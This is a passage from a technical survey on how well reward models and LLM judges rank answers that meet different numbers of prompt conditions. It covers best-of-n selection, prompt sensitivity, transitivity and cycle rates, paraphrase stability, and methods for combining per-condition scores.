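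| Verdicts per question | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, whole answer | Qwen-3-32B, checklist | Qwen-3-32B, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.297 | 0.298 | 0.147 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.165 |
| 7 | 0.484 | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0.163 |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.293 | 0.294 | 0.158 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first five votes. With the checklist, Qwen-3-32B gains almost nothing after three. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but it doesn't catch a violation that the judge misses in most attempts. Five votes from GLM-4.6 cost about five times as much as one and still score below a single vote from GPT-5-mini (0.519). If both judges are available, switching to GPT-5-mini may be a better use of the money.

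### Picking the best of eight

To see whether a better ranking leads to better choices, the researchers took 300 new instructions from a chat service and had one of the 16 language models write eight answers to each. Fifteen judges and reward models then chose the best answer, and people checked how many conditions it met.

| Model | Conditions met, chosen with checklist | Conditions met, chosen by whole answer |
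|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.1% | 79.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 81.7% |

Choosing by whole answer gives the better result for eight of the twelve general models, even though the checklist ranks answers better. Ties are a likely reason. A judge that overlooks violations may give several answers full marks, and the researchers average the quality of tied answers. Comparing every pair of answers can still separate these ties. A judge could use the checklist to remove the clearly worse answers and then compare those that tie for first place.

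The results fall within a narrow range. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had a tau-b of zero in whole-answer scoring, picked answers that met 79.6% of their conditions, so random choice would probably do about as well. The best judge scored about six percentage points higher.

Models' scores on *IF-RewardBench* predicted these results better than their scores on three older benchmarks. For example, Malik and colleagues' precise-instruction set tests only whether a model picks the best answer, and on it the Skywork model scores 64.4% and GLM-4.6 scores 51.3%. *IF-RewardBench* ranks GLM-4.6 higher, and GLM-4.6 also chose better from eight answers. However, the same team labelled both the new answers and the benchmark by the same procedure, which may favour *IF-RewardBench*.

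### Do reward models ignore the prompt?

One possible reason for the poor rankings is that reward models' scores depend little on what the prompt asked for. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this with mathematics problems in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They removed the question from a reward model's input, or replaced it with one from another problem, and measured how often the highest-scoring solution was correct.

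| Reward model and number of solutions | No selection | Right question | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

(All figures are averages over four sets of problems.)

Without the question, the first model kept about 80% of the benefit of selection, and the second kept about 70%. Removing the question also changed the solutions' ranking less than removing the first half of each solution did. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent.

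Giving the models the wrong question hurt their performance more than giving them no question, and for the second model it eliminated the whole benefit. A model that ignored the question would have scored the same with the right question, the wrong one or none. In a further experiment, changing the numbers in the question affected the scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The models therefore use the question, but can often rank answers without it.

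Judging an answer without seeing the prompt is easier in mathematics than when the prompt sets several conditions. A mathematical solution usually repeats the quantities from the problem, and a reader can spot an algebra mistake without the question. But nothing in an answer about autumn leaves reveals that the user banned the word "green". Removing the prompt should therefore harm judgments more when the task is to check conditions, but these experiments didn't test that.

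Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, instead kept the answers fixed and changed what the prompt asks for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in clearly different styles, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote four prompts, each designed to make a different answer the best. In one task, the answers define armed robbery. A request for a precise legal definition suits the terse, formal answer, while a request for a definition for a safety workshop with teenagers suits the longer, casual one.

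In this design, a model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four answers the same way, so it would pick the right answer for exactly one prompt in four and get half of the pairs right. The best result on pairs was 69.97%, from the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The best result for picking one answer from four was 49.27%, from Qwen3-235B, a general model told to rank all four answers at once. Both results are well above what a model would get by ignoring the prompt, but even the best model at picking one answer from four was wrong about half the time.

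Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice and checked whether the full ranking stayed the same in all three versions. The Skywork model kept its ranking in 57.95% of cases and Qwen3-235B in only 16.34%, although their accuracy was almost equal. Random rankings would agree about 0.2% of the time. The scoring method seems to account for much of the difference, because Qwen3-235B kept its ranking in 40.01% of cases when it scored the answers one at a time. Scoring them this way also lowered its accuracy on pairs from 69.77% to 58.08%.

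*RMGAP* shows that reward models can respond to a change in the prompt, but it doesn't test how they rank answers that meet different numbers of conditions. Each prompt describes a situation that suits the overall style of one of four answers. The benchmark doesn't rank the other three or list the conditions each answer meets and misses. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and people inspected only a fifth of the tasks, so some of the intended matches may be debatable.

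The same design would work for conditions. A tester could score answers A and B about autumn leaves under a prompt that requires a closing question, and then under one that forbids it. All else being equal, B's score relative to A should fall under the second prompt. Since the answers stay the same, neither their length nor their writing quality could explain a change.

### What training pairs teach

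Another explanation is that the two answers in a training pair usually differ in many ways at once. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two answers describe the function of mitochondria. One correctly says in a single sentence that they produce the cell's energy. The other is longer and wrongly says that they make proteins. A reward model scores the first at 1.23 and the second at −0.92, but these scores don't show whether the second scored lower because of its error or its length. A model trained on such a pair can learn to prefer shorter answers instead of correct ones.

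Huo and colleagues tested what reward models represent by training a small classifier on each model's final internal state. For four models trained on preferences, the classifier separated correct from incorrect answers 70% to 73% of the time. When it had to separate incorrect, partially correct and correct answers, its accuracy was only 44% to 52%. Random guessing among the three labels would be 33% accurate, and the accuracy for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, an ordinary chat model, was 37%.

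The models therefore contain some information about partial correctness, but not much. The evidence is indirect because the labels came from annotators' general ratings, not from a count of the conditions each answer met. The classifier also shows only what information the models contain, and that information may not affect their scores.

The results of *IF-RewardBench* fit this explanation. Its pairs exclude large differences in style or writing quality, so a model that relies on those qualities has little basis for choosing between the answers, and the dedicated reward models do poorly. But their small size or the length of the instructions might also explain the poor results. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train two versions of one reward model, one on ordinary pairs and one on pairs that differ in a single condition, and compare them on the same test.

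### What Bradley-Terry training guarantees

Even with accurate labels, Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee that a reward model will respect preferences that everyone shares. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) studies this problem by treating each answer as a point in space and each principle, such as being helpful or non-toxic, as a voter that prefers answers further in its own direction. If every voter prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get a higher reward, a requirement economists call Pareto optimality.

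Earlier work had shown that training can violate this requirement when the reward is linear, meaning it is also a direction in the same space. Hollender and Kraiczy explain why with an example of one voter and three answers. The table adds numbers to their example. The voter's direction is (0.5, 1), and the learned direction must have length 1.

| Answer | Position | Value to the voter | Learned reward |
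|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Z | (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The voter ranks the answers X, Y, Z, but training produces the order X, Z, Y. X is far from the other two, so the penalty falls most when the reward separates X from them. Y and Z are close together, so ranking them wrongly adds little to the penalty. The total penalty is 1.34 for the learned direction and 1.68 for the voter's own direction, even though the voter's direction ranks all three answers correctly.

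The limit on length causes the error in this example, because a longer vector in the voter's direction could separate all three answers. Disagreement among several voters can have a similar effect without an explicit limit, since a large reward difference between two answers is penalized heavily whenever some voters prefer the lower-scoring one.

More flexible rewards don't always remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations can still occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and, under suitable limits on the network's parameters, with neural networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width. For linear rewards, they prove that Pareto optimality holds in an idealised case where the compared answers differ equally in every direction and are always the same distance apart.

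Conditions could take the place of principles, but the match is imperfect. The theorem covers pairs on which every voter has a strict preference, but when one answer dominates another by a single condition, as B does C, most voters would be indifferent. Conditions that an answer either meets or misses also don't behave like smooth directions in space. The proofs show that suitably arranged data can cause a violation, but they don't show how often real training data does.

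The result is still useful for choosing training data. Two answers that differ on one minor condition, like Y and Z, may be close together in a model's internal representation, so larger differences between other answers could have most of the influence on training. A developer could test this by giving such close pairs more weight and checking whether the reward model then makes fewer errors on dominance pairs.

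## Checking whether a model contradicts itself

The tests so far compare a model's ranking with an order justified in advance, which usually requires labeling which conditions each answer meets. A tester can find some errors without labels. If a judge prefers answer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, no ranking can agree with all three verdicts. A tester can also find contradictions by having the model score two answers separately and then compare them directly, by swapping the answers' positions, or by rewording the prompt or an answer without changing which conditions the answer meets.

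These checks need only extra calls to the model, but a model can pass them all and still rank answers wrongly.

### Why single scores can't form a cycle

Suppose a reward model gives each answer a single score that depends only on the prompt and that answer, and that stays the same every time the model is run. If $s_X > s_Y$ and $s_Y > s_Z$, then $s_X > s_Z$, so a cycle is impossible. But a generative reward model that samples a new score for each comparison can produce a cycle, and so can a listwise judge whose score for an answer depends on the other answers in the set.

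A ranking without cycles can still be badly wrong. In the water notice example, B dominates C and C dominates E, so E should rank last of the three. The table shows a scalar model that ranks E first, scoring E at 3, B at 2 and C at 1. It also shows two judges that compare pairs.

| Pair | Better answer | Scalar model | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | B | B | B | B |
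| C and E | C | E | C | E |
| B and E | B | E | E | E |
| Cycle? | no | no | yes | no |
| Errors | – | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The scalar model ranks E first, although both other notices dominate it. The second judge makes the same two errors, and neither produces a cycle. The first judge contradicts itself but gets more pairs right than either of the others. A low cycle rate therefore doesn't show that a model is accurate on dominance pairs.

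Interpreting the cycle rate also requires knowing the rate expected by chance. Three comparisons without ties have eight possible combinations of verdicts, and two of them are cycles, so a judge that picked at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

### Separate scores against direct comparison

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, define two kinds of inconsistency. The first concerns a judge that scores answers x and y separately and then compares them. Let $C(x,y)$ be 1 if it prefers x, −1 if it prefers y and 0 for a tie. The pair is in conflict if

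$$\text{sign}(S_x - S_y) \neq C(x,y)$$

and the conflict ratio is the share of pairs for which this holds. The definition covers more than outright reversals. If two answers both score 4 and the judge then prefers one of them, the pair counts as a conflict, although the five-point scale may simply have been too coarse to separate them.

The second kind involves only comparisons. A triple of answers x, y and z is inconsistent if the judge prefers x to y and y to z but doesn't prefer x to z. It is also inconsistent if x ties with y and y ties with z, but x and z don't tie. The non-transitivity ratio is the share of groups of four or five answers that contain at least one inconsistent triple.

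Wang and colleagues tested judges on questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, two sets of general chat prompts. Each cell in the table gives the result for the ordinary method, followed by the result for their remedy.

| Judge | Score conflicts | Inconsistent groups of four | Inconsistent groups of five | Agreement with reference verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65 → 29.15 | 32.42 → 8.07 | 54.69 → 17.76 | 72.06 → 78.91 |
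| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73 → 23.75 | 20.26 → 3.79 | 37.03 → 8.46 | 75.67 → 81.68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32 → 14.89 | 7.23 → 1.94 | 15.22 → 4.40 | 80.42 → 81.61 |
| GPT-4o | 27.95 → 22.60 | 11.70 → 2.83 | 24.33 → 6.01 | 78.67 → 81.51 |

(All figures are percentages.)

The figures for groups of five look high partly because each group contains ten triples. If inconsistent triples occurred independently, the 15.22% for Llama-3.1-70B would correspond to about 1.6% of triples being inconsistent.

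The remedy for scores is to average all the grades a judge might give, weighted by their probabilities, instead of keeping only the grade it outputs. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both would normally score 4, but their averages are 4.4 and 3.6. Wang and colleagues also widen the scale to 100 points. A reimplementation should start from log-probabilities, as the paper's text implies, because the printed equation exponentiates the probabilities themselves. On a 100-point scale, that would make all the grades almost equally likely.

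For comparisons, the ordinary method shows the judge each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. The remedy adds the probabilities from the two orders. Suppose x has a 70% chance of winning and y has 20% when x comes first, and x has 40% and y has 50% when x comes second. The totals are 1.1 for x and 0.7 for y, so x wins, whereas the ordinary method would have recorded a tie. A variant chooses between the two orders using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the judge's probabilities.

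Wang and colleagues trace most of the inconsistent triples to ties. Since the remedy breaks many ties, part of the improvement follows from how inconsistency is defined. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of inconsistent groups of five fell by 71%, but agreement with the reference verdicts rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Agreement rose by six to seven points for the two smaller judges, so for them the remedy also corrected a fair number of verdicts.

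The conflict ratio doesn't separate small disagreements from reversals. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, separate them by measuring preferences in money. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a person's preferences. One query asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Another asked how much the price of one offer would have to change before the person had no preference between two offers. If a model values two rooms at $300 and $260 and their listed prices are equal, it should answer $40 to the second query. An answer of $10 contradicts the separate values but still favours the same room.

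Each model was tested with 48 such checks, with 15 calls per query. Depending on the model, the two methods differed by more than sampling error in 42% to 88% of checks, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 12.5%. If reward models behave similarly, switching from scores to comparisons would seldom change the winner in best-of-n selection. It could matter more in GRPO, where the size of the gaps between scores affects training. But hotel room prices are very different from answer scores, so a developer would have to check this directly.

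### How often judges produce cycles

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, a dataset of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) report cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. They set the sampling temperature to zero and took the majority of three verdicts for each comparison, so random variation between calls is unlikely to explain many of these cycles.

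The rates are hard to compare with others because Jahan and colleagues treat some triples as untestable. For example, if Y beats both X and Z, comparing X with Z can't complete a cycle. If the rates cover only triples in which Y wins one comparison and loses the other, random verdicts would produce cycles 50% of the time, not 25%. In that case, the rates over all triples would be about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7%, assuming Y is equally likely to be the best, middle or worst of the three when there is no cycle. The paper also doesn't give the number of triples alongside the rates, so their margins of error are unknown.

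An average also doesn't show where the cycles occur. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. When the judges compared coherence, cycles made up only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples on average, but between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle. On the worst article, Mistral-Small-3.1 produced cycles in 17 of the 56 possible triples (30.4%). Random verdicts would produce 14 cycles on average, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20.

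Gupta and Kumar recommend reporting the distribution across documents as well as the average. For a reward test, that means the distribution across prompts. A developer could then have people review the few very inconsistent prompts or leave them out of training.

They also tried repairing the rankings by reversing the smallest set of verdicts that would remove every cycle. Compared with ranking by share of wins, the repair brought the ranking closer to the human one for one judge, moved it further away for another and made no difference for the other two. Both changes were equivalent to moving a single pair. Removing a contradiction doesn't show which verdict was wrong.

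### Swapping the answers' positions

A judge's preference for one position can create or hide cycles, depending on how the tester orders each pair. Suppose a judge always chooses the first answer it reads. If the tester presents X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, the verdicts form a cycle. If the tester reverses the last pair, the verdicts form a consistent ranking. Gupta and Kumar do not describe swapping positions, so position may have created some of their cycles or hidden others. A tester should present every pair in both orders before counting cycles.

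The result to report is the share of pairs on which the preferred answer changes. Jahan and colleagues instead report the change in accuracy, which rose by 0.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 for Gemini-2.5-flash and 1.7 for Llama-4-Scout. A small change in accuracy can hide many contradictions. If a judge gets 70 of 100 pairs right, and swapping the answers turns ten right verdicts wrong and ten wrong verdicts right, its accuracy stays at 70% although a fifth of its verdicts have changed.

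A scalar reward model that reads one answer at a time passes this check automatically. It can still fail when the tester rewords something.

### Rewording the prompt or the answer

A rewording test is fair only if the new text meets the same conditions as the old one. Jahan and colleagues used software to replace words with synonyms or make small spelling changes, choosing edits likely to mislead a smaller classifier. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 3% in relative terms with the synonyms and by 11% with the spelling changes. But a lower score for the misspelt answer is justified if the prompt requires correct spelling.

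In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people check that each rewording left every condition's label unchanged. Of the studies in this section, only theirs tests stability on prompts with several conditions. Most of the others use general comparisons of quality, so the rates they report may not apply to partly correct answers.

The benchmark has 141 instructions with 653 conditions, an average of 4.6 each. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote one answer to each instruction. It was chosen because a stronger model would have made fewer mistakes. People then labelled each condition "yes" (555 conditions), "partial" (33) or "no" (65). Three annotators labelled the same tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88.

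GPT-5 mini rewrote the answers by rewording phrases or rearranging sentences and paragraphs. People kept 201 of the 282 possible rewrites. One instruction requires two sentences without the letter "e". The original answer breaks this rule only in its second sentence, but the paraphrase also breaks it in the first by changing "glows" to "shimmers". Both versions are labeled "no", so a judge that moved from "partial" to "no" would count as unstable, even though the violation did get worse.

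Lee and colleagues also changed the judge's prompt by reordering the conditions, formatting them differently or moving whole sections. In a separate test, they ran the original prompt five times with random sampling. The table gives the accuracy of the verdicts and the macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The last three columns show how often a verdict changed. For repeated runs, a condition counts as changed if any of its five verdicts differs from the others.

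| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | Repeated runs (%) | Prompt changed (%) | Answer reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 77.5 | 0.592 | 9.49 | 9.04 | 7.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 80.9 | 0.616 | 14.70 | 8.63 | 7.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 82.1 | 0.607 | 5.72 | 6.36 | 4.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 82.8 | 0.637 | 5.21 | 6.18 | 4.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 82.2 | 0.585 | 2.94 | 5.66 | 4.48 |
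| Claude Haiku 4.5 | on | 84.8 | 0.603 | 14.09 | 7.15 | 7.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | off | 85.5 | 0.518 | 7.35 | 5.64 | 3.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | on | 83.6 | 0.569 | 14.77 | 6.71 | 7.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 85.8 | 0.598 | 6.58 | 2.91 | 4.02 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 85.3 | 0.529 | 24.20 | 6.28 | 3.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | – | 77.0 | 0.441 | 35.38 | 10.52 | 4.45 |
| Always "yes" | – | 85.0 | 0.306 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

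The last row is calculated for a hypothetical program that marks every condition "yes". It would be more accurate than eight of the eleven judge settings and would never contradict itself, but it would miss every fault, and its macro-F1 is by far the lowest in the table. A judge can therefore score well on both accuracy and stability and still be useless for ranking partly correct answers.

The real judges were also best at recognising "yes" and worst at recognising "partial". Most of them marked a partly satisfied condition "yes" more often than "partial". This matches *IF-RewardBench*, where judges also missed violations. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 33 partial labels.

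Reasoning raised the macro-F1 of all four judges tested with and without it, but it made three of them less stable across repeated runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 2.9% of conditions without reasoning and 14.1% with it. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more stable on every measure.

For most judges, repeated runs gave different verdicts most often on instructions with two conditions, and longer lists didn't make verdicts less stable. Lee and colleagues suggest that short lists may make the boundaries between "yes", "partial" and "no" less clear.

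Changes in wording made wrong verdicts right about as often as the reverse, so average accuracy would again miss much of the instability. Llama 3.2 3B also had formatting problems. Its rate of changed verdicts for altered prompts rises from 10.5% to 27.6% if replies that a program couldn't read are counted as changes.

Changed verdicts add up across conditions, as labelling errors do, so even a low rate of them can affect rankings. The benchmark doesn't measure this effect, because it has only one original answer per instruction.

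### Noise or several standards

Noise could explain cycles if a judge has a single underlying score for each answer but a random error affects each comparison. Cycles should then be most common among answers of nearly equal quality. Gupta and Kumar call the violations "sparse noise" when they explain why the repair didn't help, but they also write that the pattern across documents is "not random noise". The two descriptions are compatible if the errors are random but concentrated where the summaries are hard to tell apart.

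The other explanation is that the judge applies different standards at different times. This can happen when a prompt doesn't settle how much each condition should count. Suppose notice X gives only the hours, Y only the floors and Z only the boiler instructions, and the judge uses one of three sets of weights for each comparison.

| Weight of hours | Weight of floors | Weight of boiler | Resulting order |
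|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | X, Y, Z |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Y, Z, X |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Z, X, Y |

Every row gives a consistent ranking. But if the judge uses each row a third of the time, it prefers X to Y in two-thirds of their comparisons, and likewise Y to Z and Z to X. Majority votes therefore form a cycle, and collecting more votes makes the cycle more likely to appear. This is known in social choice theory as Condorcet's voting paradox.

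Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around one ordering could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. If every item has one score and the errors are independent, the probabilities must obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity:

$$p_{XY} \geq \tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{YZ} \geq \tfrac12 \;\Rightarrow\; p_{XZ} \geq \max(p_{XY},\, p_{YZ})$$

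where $p_{XY}$ is the probability of choosing X over Y. If a model prefers X to Y 70% of the time and Y to Z 60% of the time, it must prefer X to Z at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule by more than noise around one ordering would produce in nearly all cases, and significant violations remained when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that combines several orderings:

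$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how often ordering k applies, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item i in that ordering, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that a choice is made at random with equal odds. With one ordering and no random choices, this is the Bradley-Terry model. In most cases, the combined model predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ordering did.

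This is good evidence that the violations are not simple noise, but weaker evidence that a model applies several standards. In about nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced essentially one ordering, so something other than several standards must explain the violations there. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors affecting several comparisons at once could look like separate orderings.

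Two of the four tasks have factual answers. When comparing the populations of American cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. Only one order is correct, so these orderings reflect confusion about the facts, not different values. The other two tasks, which joke is funnier and whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, leave more room for real differences in standards. None of the four involves answers to a prompt with several conditions.

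Unsettled weights on different qualities can't explain every cycle either. Gupta and Kumar found cycles even when they told the judge to compare a single quality, such as fluency. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues had judges compare answers on factuality, coherence or helpfulness alone, and Llama-3.1-70B was still inconsistent on 18% of triples under the ordinary method. Naming one criterion doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts, though a word like "coherence" may itself cover several standards.

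Labels for each condition let a tester separate the possible causes of a cycle. B dominates E, so if the notices are otherwise equal, any cycle that includes a preference for E over B contains an error, whatever the weights. But in the cycle of X, Y and Z, each verdict fits some set of weights. The tester can state the weights in the prompt and repeat those comparisons with the notices in both orders. If the cycles mostly disappear, unsettled weights probably caused them.

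## Combining condition scores without reversing the order

A judge that checks conditions one at a time returns a score for each, which a developer must then combine into one reward, usually by averaging. With continuous scores, the average can be higher for an answer that meets fewer conditions, even when the judge is right about every condition.

Of the four earlier answers about autumn leaves, A has three sentences and avoids "green", B meets only the condition of ending with a question, C meets all three conditions, and D meets none. Suppose the judge uses the log-probability scores of Fan and colleagues, which are positive when "Yes" is more likely than "No". Suppose also that its confidence is very high for the closing question and lower for the other two conditions.

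| Answer | Three sentences | No "green" | Closing question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| A | 1 | 1 | −4 | −0.67 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −4 | −2.00 |

B outranks A even though every score has the right sign. A score of 1 means a 73% probability of "Yes" and a score of 4 means 98%, so the judge's confidence about one condition raises B's average.

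### Splitting the difference into three parts

Fan and colleagues define a condition's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet the condition minus its average score for answers that miss it. In the table the gains are 2, 2 and 8. They call such differences reward gain imbalance, and they trace its effect by writing the score of answer i on condition k as

$$D_{ik} = a_k + \Delta_k Y_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

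Here $a_k$ is the average score for answers that miss the condition, $\Delta_k$ is the gain, and $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if the answer meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The residual $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the difference between this answer's score and the judge's average score for answers with the same $Y_{ik}$.

Now subtract the average score of answer j from that of answer i. The $a_k$ cancel, because they are the same for both answers. Let $t_k = Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}$, which is 1 if only i meets condition k, −1 if only j does, and 0 otherwise. These values add up to $S_i - S_j$, the difference in the number of conditions met. Writing each gain as the average gain $\bar\Delta$ plus its distance from that average gives

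$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base term}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)\,t_k}_{\text{gain term}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual term}}$$

where K is the number of conditions. The equation is exact for any set of scores, because the residuals absorb whatever the gains don't explain.

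For A and B, the average gain is 4 and A meets one more condition, so the base term is 4/3, or 1.33. A's two conditions each have a gain 2 below the average, and B's condition has a gain 4 above the average, so the gain term is (−2 − 2 − 4)/3, or −2.67. The residuals are all zero. The total is −1.33, so B leads by 1.33, as the table shows.

C and B form a dominance pair because C meets every condition that B meets and two more. The base term is 2.67 and the gain term is −1.33, so C stays ahead by 1.33. Together, these terms equal the sum of $\Delta_k t_k$ divided by K, so the gains act as weights. Unequal positive gains can narrow the lead in a dominance pair but can't reverse it, so any reversal must come from the residual term. When only count order ranks a pair, either the gain term or the residual term can reverse it.

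This helps a tester diagnose errors. If an averaged reward misorders dominance pairs, the judge has scored particular answers badly, and equalising the gains won't fix the cause. The argument fails if a gain is zero or negative, meaning the judge can't detect the condition or tends to score it backwards.

### Do unequal gains cause errors in practice?

Fan and colleagues tested two judges, Mistral-7B and the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, on two sets of answers with a label for every condition. The first set is PointRubric's training split, which has 417 groups of answers. The second, RubricHub-6, has 565 groups. To build it, the researchers took prompts with 16 conditions, had GPT-6 Astra write new answers, and kept six per prompt that met different numbers of conditions. A model supplied the labels for this second set, so some apparent errors there may be labelling errors.

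The table shows the share of pairs that the plain average ranks correctly by count, split by whether the gain term favours the better or the worse answer.

| Judge and data | Gain term helps | Gain term hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 99.00% | 86.44% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 97.24% | 75.71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 98.08% | 94.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 98.26% | 89.90% |

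In all four settings, errors are more common when the gain term hurts, and the difference is larger for the weaker judge. The figures cover only groups in which every condition has at least one answer that meets it and one that misses it, because the gain is undefined otherwise. That leaves 303 of the PointRubric groups but only 121 of the RubricHub-6 groups. The gain term is zero for some pairs, such as when one answer meets every condition and the other meets none. Both judges ranked all of the zero-gain pairs correctly.

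When Fan and colleagues equalised the gains by subtracting $a_k$ from each score and dividing by $\Delta_k$, the share of PointRubric groups that Mistral-7B ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. The share also fell in the other three settings. This adjustment used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't have during training.

Their explanation is that dividing by the gains also rescales the residuals. Suppose the judge mistakenly scores C at −1.4 instead of 1 for avoiding "green", while the gains, estimated from a larger set of answers, stay at 2, 2 and 8. The plain average still puts C ahead of A, at 1.20 to −0.67. Equalising the gains changes A's scores to 1, 1 and 0 and C's to 1, −0.2 and 1, so A leads by 0.67 to 0.60. The 2.4-point error takes more than a whole condition's credit off C's total, because the gain on that condition is only 2. On the closing question,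 where the gain is 8, the same error would take off less than a third of a condition's credit.

The test also has a flaw that probably exaggerates the losses from equalising. When all the answers in a group met a condition, or all missed it, the researchers left that condition's scores unchanged. Mistral-7B's gains on PointRubric average about 22 points, so a condition rescaled to a gain of 1 may be combined with an unscaled one whose scores vary by several points through chance alone. By the counts above, this affects 27% of the PointRubric groups and 79% of the RubricHub-6 groups. The largest drop, from 36.99% to 21.95%, is on RubricHub-6. Equalising probabilities instead of raw scores avoids most of this mismatch, because probabilities already lie between 0 and 1. It still led to drops, but smaller ones of 0.9 to 5.5 percentage points, so the large losses with raw scores shouldn't all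 count against equalising.

### Clipping extreme scores

Instead of equalising the gains, Fan and colleagues limit how much any single score can contribute. Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, needs no labels and works on one group of answers at a time:

1. Put the scores for all answers and all conditions into one sorted list.
2. Try every split of the list into a lower and an upper part, except between equal scores.
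3. For each split, find the median of each part and add up the distances from the scores to the median of their own part.
4. Keep the split with the smallest total. Its two medians become the lower and upper limits.
5. Replace any score outside the limits with the nearer limit, then average each answer's scores as usual.

The autumn answers' scores are −4, −4, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4. Splitting this list in the middle gives medians of −1 and 1 and a total distance of 12. The other two splits, after the first two scores and before the last two, each give 14. With limits of −1 and 1, A's scores become 1, 1 and −1, and B's become −1, −1 and 1. A now leads B with an average of 0.33 to −0.33, and the full order is C, A, B, D.

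Clipping can also discard useful information. With the mistaken −1.4 for C, the limits stay at −1 and 1, and C's clipped scores are 1, −1 and 1. C then ties with A, although the plain average ranked the two correctly. With a smaller error, such as a score of −0.5, C would still rank above A because that score lies inside the limits.

This table gives the share of groups ranked entirely correctly by count.

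| Rule | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.30% | 14.87% | 84.89% | 36.99% |
| Equalised gains (uses true labels) | 70.26% | 12.39% | 79.14% | 21.95% |
| Yes-or-no count | 31.41% | 2.30% | 62.83% | 17.17% |
| Average probability | 74.58% | 13.45% | 85.13% | 36.11% |
| RLVR² | 65.95% | 13.81% | 84.65% | 38.76% |
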